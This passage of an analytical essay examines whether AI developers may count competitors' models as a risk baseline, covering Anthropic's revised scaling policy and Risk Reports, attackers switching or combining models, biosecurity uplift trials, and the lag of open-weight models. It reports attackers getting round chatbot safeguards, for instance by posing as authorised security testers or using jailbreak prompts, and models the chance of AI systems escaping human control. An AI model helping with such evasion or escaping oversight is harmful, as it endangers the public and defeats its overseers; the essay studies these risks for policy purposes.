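Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They were mainly concerned that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They worried less about this than some others did, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional.

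They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic, without becoming more open in return. They thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They wrote that Anthropic would in effect be assessing itself, because outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

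In its favour, they thought Anthropic was better off admitting its constraints than keeping promises it would not follow. If it had kept both the promise and the competitor clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't. Karnofsky describes a similar pressure inside the company. The old policy could have forced Anthropic to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

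Version 3 reduces this pressure but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it finds that the risk is high, but it may have to publish an awkward comparison with its competitors and persuade its board and the Trust. It can still avoid both steps by finding that the risk is low.

Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also valued a new public list of safety goals, though Anthropic doesn't treat the goals as binding. They concluded that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies responded.

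The change also lost Anthropic some trust. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that the company had clearly stated in the old policy when it would pause, and that the policy's value had always depended on it leading to regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. The commenter compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

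Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He disputes that the company can revise its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that this change took a year from when he first pushed for it in February 2025. This matters for any competitor clause, because the clause gives the public little assurance if the company can rewrite its conditions when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, but nobody outside the company can veto them.

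### The first Risk Reports under the new policy

Anthropic doesn't need marginal risk analysis as long as it can show that the absolute risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers its models as of July 15. The Next Web reports that it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of the report covering both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given other developers' models.

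METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If the risk rises as its models improve, Anthropic will need better safeguards or will have to rely instead on comparisons with its competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) that the company has warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

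Outsiders' ability to check the comparison then depends on the terms of their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after seeing only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. For the November review, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

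## Whether a similar model elsewhere cancels the added harm

A moving baseline depends on the premise that once one dangerous model is available, a second model of equal ability adds almost no harm. OpenAI partly relied on this premise when it released gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines relied on it more heavily for Inkling. The premise is plausible for an attacker who would otherwise have used the other model. It is much less plausible for somebody in distress who gets bad advice from a chatbot, because that person wasn't looking for a dangerous model. The premise also needs a separate argument when the danger is that an AI system escapes human control.

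Williams and colleagues consider when a company could lower its safeguards to the level of a competitor with an equally capable model without increasing the total risk of misuse. Attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question whether the first two conditions always hold and consider the third unlikely.

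The worked example shows how much depends on switching. Attackers who use the developer's closed model succeed 9% of the time without safeguards and 4% of the time with them, while those who use the best open-weight model succeed 8% of the time. Let s be the share of attackers who would turn to the open-weight model if the safeguards got in their way. The average success rate with safeguards is then 8s + 4(1 − s) per cent, so for every hundred attempts the safeguards prevent

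9 − [8s + 4(1 − s)] = 5 − 4s

successful attacks. If everyone switches, the safeguards prevent only one. If half switch, they prevent three, and if nobody does, they prevent five. A developer that chooses the open-weight baseline is in effect assuming that every attacker will switch.

### Whether attackers know about the other model

Attackers may use the model they have heard of instead of the one that would help them most. If a famous chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because an obscure model has none, the change helps attackers who would never have found the obscure model.

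Criminals seem to talk mostly about famous models. According to Cyber Daily, the security company CrowdStrike found that users of hacking forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Gemini came second, followed by Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines discussions of AI on cybercrime forums since November 2022. ChatGPT came up most often among the six products they searched for by name, and most of the criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products, not tools made for crime. Forum posts are only a rough guide to which models criminals use, though, since most of the mentions CrowdStrike counted were about outages, new versions and performance.

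The trade in "criminal AI" is a clearer case of attackers not knowing what is available. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found that sellers rarely offer a model trained for crime. They typically sell a mainstream model with a jailbreak prompt, resell access to a legitimate service at a higher price, or take the money and disappear. Some buyers may be paying for convenience, but those who fall for the fakes probably don't know that they could download a free model without safeguards.

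This kind of ignorance may not last long. Criminals who spend weeks on an attack have time to look for better tools, and they share what they find. A developer can therefore expect ignorance to stop people who act on impulse more than people who plan.

### What it costs to switch

Attackers can sometimes switch models very easily. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), an analysis by Cisco's Talos security group of hackers' prompt logs, describes an attacker who gave up on a model with safeguards and moved to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

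The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. But they often don't need to, because other people publish models with the safeguards already removed. Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown found 6,644 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", which users had downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. Much of the demand may therefore come from people who aren't attackers, but attackers can download the same models.

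Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from a propaganda campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider operation ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

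However, the operation also had hundreds of staff who could have written the plan themselves. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but nobody outside the operation knows whether another model took ChatGPT's place or whether the plan was worse without it. The posts OpenAI found attracted very little attention, and many had no likes or replies.

Other attackers go to some trouble to keep using closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers whose logs Talos recovered used mostly closed models. Some appeared to use compromised business accounts instead of paying for computing themselves. A hacker with a stolen account might have to pay for hardware or a host to switch to a large open-weight model.

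CrowdStrike also studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. All four got round the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. If DeepSeek had been just as useful to them, they would have had little reason to use a closed model whose provider could ban them.

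There is also evidence of attackers moving from closed models to open ones. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, describes a report by the security company ReliaQuest, which found that criminals could not reliably get round the safeguards of leading closed models and were moving to uncensored versions of open models such as Qwen and Mistral. These gave worse results but behaved more predictably, and because they ran locally, no provider could cut off a session. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state have also adopted models from DeepSeek, an open-weight developer.

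These findings don't show which models attackers prefer. Talos looked at logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it was likely to find mostly closed models. Both Talos and CrowdStrike also saw only the attackers who had left their files exposed. But the attackers in ReliaQuest's account accepted lower quality when they switched, so the safeguards on the better models still hindered them.

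Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that safeguards were helping to limit the spread of new AI-related harms. This would be surprising if every criminal who was refused switched to an equally good model.

### What attackers gain by using both

Even an attacker who knows about every model and can switch freely may do better with two models than with one. In an earlier example, one model scored 80% on planning and 40% on troubleshooting, and another scored the reverse. Suppose these scores are the chances of completing each of two stages of an attack. An attacker with only one of the models succeeds 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4). An attacker with both can use each for the stage it is better at, and succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Adding the second model doubles the success rate even though it is no more capable overall than the first.

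Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed experimentally in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills used at least two commercial AI services "in complementary roles" to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. One service did most of the planning and programming, and the other gave extra help when the attacker was stuck inside a particular victim's network. The provider of the second service could not have excused weak safeguards by saying that the first was available, because the attacker already had the first and still wanted more help.

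An attack on several Mexican government agencies shows that it can be hard to tell whether an attacker is switching between models or combining them. The attacker first used Claude, then turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped responding to certain requests, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* adds that OpenAI said its tools had refused to comply. If so, ChatGPT's safeguards were useful even though another company's model had already helped with the attack.

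Attackers also combine models that do different jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A developer that compares its language model only with other language models would miss the harm from this combination.

All these cases involve hacking, fraud or propaganda, which are common enough to study. They are weak evidence of how someone planning a biological attack would choose a model. Such a person might search longer for the best model, because the work could take months, or might lack the expertise to tell which model is best.

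### Accidents and the number of people exposed

People who come to harm by accident don't choose a model for its weak safeguards. Someone who asks a chatbot for help during a mental health crisis gets that chatbot's answer, whatever another chatbot would have said. Williams and colleagues point out that, for accidents such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, lowering safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged only if it doesn't expose more people.

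Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms five in every 100,000 each year, or 500 people. A more careful company has 50 million users and harms one in every 100,000, also 500 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its chatbot will harm 2,500 people a year, raising the total from 1,000 to 3,000. The company could truthfully say that its chatbot was no more dangerous than the rival's, but the 2,000 additional victims would all be its own users, whom its previous safeguards would have protected.

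A new chatbot adds no harm if it only attracts people who already use an equally harmful one and who don't spend more time on the new one. It can reduce total harm if it is safer. If a million people moved from the rival's chatbot to the careful company's, the number harmed would fall by 40 a year. To make this argument, a company needs evidence about where its users come from, which another model's safety record can't provide.

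Williams and colleagues suggest that harms from the way AI changes institutions and incentives might also grow with each further deployment. If so, a rival's weak safeguards would be a poor excuse for these harms too, though they are harder to count.

### Two calculations about loss of control

If an AI system can cause a disaster by escaping human control, each additional system adds another chance of disaster. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of escaping and the chances are independent. With two systems, the chance that neither escapes is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. The chance that at least one escapes is therefore 1.99%, so the second system nearly doubles the risk.

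A commenter who replied online to the critics of marginal risk gave a counterexample. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to align it, meaning that it does kill everyone. If it is aligned, it prevents others from building a dangerous one. Only the first such system matters, so with n developers the chance of catastrophe is

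0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Number of developers | Each system has a 1% chance of escaping | Each developer is 80% likely to build a dangerous AI, and the first is 90% likely to be misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 89.28% |

In the commenter's example, the third developer raises the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The two calculations differ so much because one starts from a low risk and the other from near-certainty. When each system is unlikely to escape, two escapes rarely coincide, so the combined risk is almost the sum of the separate risks. When two developers already have a 96% chance of producing at least one dangerous system, a third can add risk only in the remaining 4% of cases. If each developer in the commenter's example had only a 1% chance of building such a system, the second would again nearly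 double the risk, from 0.9% to 1.79%.

The argument requires near-certainty that someone will build a dangerous system, but not that it will end badly. Suppose every developer is certain to build one, but the first system built has only a 1% chance of being misaligned. If an aligned system stops all later dangerous ones, the risk is 1% however many developers there are. If it doesn't, each later system adds another chance of disaster, as in the first calculation.

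A small proportional increase in risk can still be large in absolute terms. In the commenter's own scenario, which they called terrible, the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, almost three times as much as in the low-risk example.

Neither calculation accounts for flaws that systems may share because their developers use similar technology. Suppose half of each system's 1% risk comes from a flaw that would make both escape, and the other half from mistakes specific to that system. The chance that at least one escapes is then about 1.5%, so the second system adds half a percentage point. If all the risk came from the shared flaw, the second system would add nothing. Developers don't know how much of the risk is shared, so they can't assume that a rival's system means their own adds no risk.

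Two escapes could also be worse than one. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or become even harder to control by exchanging code and strategies. A second system could add to the expected harm even if it didn't make a first escape any more likely.

### Where the premise holds

The premise that a similar model elsewhere cancels the added harm is closest to true for skilled attackers who compare models and need only one. It is weaker for novices, who may know only one famous chatbot, and for attackers who combine models.

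For harmful advice, a similar model elsewhere cancels the added harm only if the new model takes all its users from equally harmful models. For loss of control, the claim that a similar model cancels the added risk is badly wrong if each system's risk is low and independent of the others. The claim is closer to true if the systems share the same flaws, or if someone is almost certain to build a dangerous system anyway and only the first one matters.

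A developer should decide separately for each danger whether to count other models in the baseline. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, the developer may have good reason to spend less on protecting its own weights from theft, but it has no reason to weaken the safeguards that protect suicidal users.

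## What uplift trials have measured, and against what

The success rates in the worked example are invented. Researchers try to measure real ones with uplift trials, whose design comes from medicine. They randomly assign volunteers to a group with the model or a control group with only the baseline tools. If volunteers chose their own group, the most able might choose the model, and researchers could mistake their ability for the model's help. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

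Researchers report uplift as either the difference between the groups' average scores or their ratio. Marginal risk depends on the difference, because doubling a 40% success rate adds forty times as many successful attacks as doubling a 1% success rate.

A trial also produces a confidence interval, a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, the result isn't statistically significant. The model may still help an attacker, because the trial may have been too small to detect the effect.

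The control group's tools are the baseline, B. If the control group has only web search, the trial measures what the model adds for people who have no other chatbot. To measure what a release adds when open-weight models are already available, researchers would have to give the control group the best of those models.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

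### Planning trials and the safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Two studies published in early 2024 found no significant uplift. In one, a RAND study titled *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), people playing attackers planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

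OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and supplied a research version of the model that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

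Anthropic found a much larger effect in the trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

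| Tools | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so even a high score did not indicate a workable plan.

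With groups this small, the ratio is very uncertain. If ±13 is the uncertainty in each average, the true scores could be as close as 50% and 38%, a ratio of 1.3, or as far apart as 76% and 12%, a ratio of 6.3. Both averages are unlikely to be at the ends of their ranges at once, and if ±13 is instead the spread between individuals, the averages are more certain than this. No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, because even a perfect score is only four times the control group's 25%. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant the difference between the two scores.

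The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

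Anthropic released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information and better protection against theft by sophisticated non-state groups. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these safeguards before it had a model that needed them. It released the weaker Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) considered the precaution for Opus 4 largely justified, but argued that such judgements need trials of physical work as well as tests of knowledge.

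Opus 4's uplift would have looked smaller if Anthropic had measured it against the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put the ratio for Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53, using the same scoring rubric. If the control groups in the two rounds were similar, people with Opus 4 scored about 1.65 times as high as people with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's official baseline was the tools available in 2023, so the ratio for Opus 4 includes help that Sonnet 3.7 already gave.

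Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the difference between its result and RAND's to better models. That is plausible, but Anthropic also removed its model's safeguards, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of two years of progress.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising when cells look unhealthy. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help and suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts had thought.

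*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. People with no experience in a biology laboratory attempted a complex but common procedure, using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers, most of them from the research organisation Active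 Site, gave safety training but no technical instruction.

The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. The researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

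The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). There was therefore no sign that models helped people finish the sequence, but the interval is too wide to exclude a large effect.

People with models did better on some smaller measures. Of these people, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that someone with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical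 task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is partly because the participants struggled to get good advice. They could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for work with DNA. Novices may also be unable to recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This is probably the trial that Holden Karnofsky described as forthcoming in a February 2026 post. Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded this trial. The paper came out on February 18, shortly before Karnofsky's post, so the post may describe an earlier stage of the same work.

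### The gap between computer tasks and the laboratory

Another trial with models of the same generation had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who had models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models' safeguards were largely in place, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

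Ten participants came from fields such as philosophy and English and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and programming experience, and most of them did a single task. A few participants found some of the questions online. Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers, but couldn't check that they complied or that the control group never used AI elsewhere.

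Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which makes the result less impressive. Such mismatches are common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 comparisons between AI models and people and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the differences reliably.

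*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two 2026 trials and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This seems right, although the ratio of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is based on correct answers, while the ratio of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues is based on completed laboratory tasks. A person can pass on a correct answer without understanding it, but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand.

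The laboratory trial could also understate the danger. The participants were slow to exploit the models, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might learn faster, or use software built around a model after its release. But the trial could instead overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the process into separate tasks.

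Novices may be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique of the laboratory trial, argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner, because experts are already closer to being able to do harm. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, which fits this argument, but the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic tested people with more training before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's system card reports two trials. In one, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus, and they did better with the model's help. In the other, biologists with doctorates constructed catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings.

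The protocol trial also allowed a comparison with Anthropic's older models. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. The average was one error higher with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, so either Opus 4.6 was worse at this task or chance can shift such an average by about one error.

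### What the control groups had

| Trial | Task | Control group's tools | Safeguards on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Attack plans | Web search only | In place |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers | Web search only | Reduced in a research version |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | Basic laboratory work | Web search only | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Acquisition plans | Web search only | Removed |
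| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | Laboratory procedure | Web search only | Not stated |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Laboratory work | Web search only | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Computer tasks | Web search only | Largely in place |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Virus protocol | Web search only, with other groups using older Claude models | Removed |

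None of these control groups had access to a current model from another developer, open or closed. The trials therefore provide evidence about the harm a model would add in a world without AI, but almost no direct evidence about the harm it adds beyond what is possible with models people can already download.

What a trial can show also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do with stolen or open weights, or after getting past a closed model's defences. It overstates the risk from a closed model whose safeguards work. A test with safeguards estimates the risk from the product as sold, but participants in a short study may give up after a refusal that a patient attacker would get around.

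The "web search only" condition also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, points out that search engines now include AI answers and that AI has written some of the pages they find. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. Anthropic officially measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but unless researchers restrict what a control group in 2026 can find, that group gets some help from AI even without opening a chatbot.

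People in the control group can also use chatbots after hours. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 6% to 12%. If 5% of the control group secretly use one and get the full benefit, the group's success rate rises to 6.3% and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.9. If half the group does, the rate rises to 9% and the ratio falls to 1.33. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI to study, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

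It is harder to account for what participants learned from AI before the trial. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning the groups, so that both groups started with similar skills. They found no clear sign that earlier experience with models changed the effect, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task. A control group that has to give up its chatbots also differs from an attacker today, who would keep using them.

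### Why nobody tests against open-weight models

Part of the reason is probably sample size. Let p₁ be the success rate in the control group and p₂ the rate in the group with the new model. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. In the worked example, the candidate raises the success rate from 2% with web search to 9%, and a trial would need about 160 people in each group to detect this. To detect the rise from 8% with the best open-weight model to 9%, it would need about 12,200. The difference that matters most to a supporter of the moving baseline is therefore much the hardest to measure. Scoring each step of a task, instead of only success or failure, would reduce these numbers, but a small difference would still need a far larger trial than a big one.

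The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Researchers could therefore add a third group that uses the best open-weight model. With about 75 people per group, they could detect only a large advantage, but that is also what a developer most needs to know about before releasing weights.

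Without such trials, developers usually assess the moving baseline by comparing benchmark scores, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and a developer can give the same questions to its own model and every rival model it can download. They are most reassuring when scores are low, because a model that can't answer questions an expert finds easy probably can't replace the expert.

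High scores are much harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists at solving problems in their own specialties, yet novices with o3 and several other leading models did little better in the laboratory than novices with the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so benchmarks can overstate how well a person will do with a model.

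Small leads can also depend on how a developer runs the test. Anthropic reported two sets of scores on the same virology benchmark in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the updated version, Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55. In the older version, Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56. The benchmark therefore couldn't reliably rank the two models. It also could no longer help rule out danger, because both models scored far above the expert average of 0.221.

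### Why the results have not settled release decisions

The trials have left Anthropic in what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone", unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single threshold for models that would come early enough for companies to avoid causing serious risk and late enough for governments to act on the evidence. He also thinks METR's original proposal for safety frameworks overestimated how much the world would learn from capability tests.

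The researchers chose the laboratory trial's size expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer people in both groups succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, roughly one time in four.

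The trial doesn't settle whether the models are safe. The lower completion rate in the model group is consistent with safety, but the upper end of the confidence interval means the models could still be dangerous. The result should still change the views of people on both sides a little. It surprised most of the specialists and forecasters the researchers had consulted, and Righetti reports that several lowered their estimates of the current risk.

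Estimating the uplift for a whole attack from a trial adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's lower limit was a total uplift of 2.8. If an attack took three tasks, and a model made success at each 1.42 times as likely, independently of the others, the total uplift would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, just above the limit. But Hong and colleagues estimated the uplift for their three core tasks together at only 1.32, and the whole range, from 0.69 to 2.35, was below the limit. A real attack would have more stages, including some that the trial left out. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real risk from test results, and admits that it isn't sure how the two correspond. The trials also can't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many people they would harm.

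When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic required evidence that Opus 4 was safe enough for ordinary safeguards, didn't have it, and added stricter ones. A government that required evidence of serious uplift before restricting a model could have left Opus 4 unrestricted on the same results.

Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and METR counts four new frontier models released while it ran. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to deploy it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

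Anthropic now says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. For Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it based its conclusion partly on a comparison with its most capable model. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the case that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace rare specialists rested mostly on the judgements of experts who had worked with the model.

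Expert judgement is quicker than a trial, but it has no control group. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.1 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants thought they couldn't have done it without the model. They may be right, but people are unreliable judges of how much a model helps them. During the laboratory trial, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it did.

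Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. Between trials, a company would make decisions using benchmarks, then tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed more uplift than expected. This could work for a closed model if a few months of higher risk are tolerable, but not for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

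## How fast released models move the baseline

The baseline can rise before an uplift trial is finished. It usually rises in two steps. First, a developer builds a closed model with a new dangerous ability, which shows competitors that the ability is achievable. Some months later, somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do roughly the same. After that, anyone who uses a moving baseline compares each new release with a world that is already more dangerous.

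Once an open-weight model matches a closed model's capabilities, publishing the closed model's weights would add much less risk than before, even though the model is just as dangerous. How long withholding the weights protects people therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### The open-weight lag

The latest measurement of the lag in cybersecurity is Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

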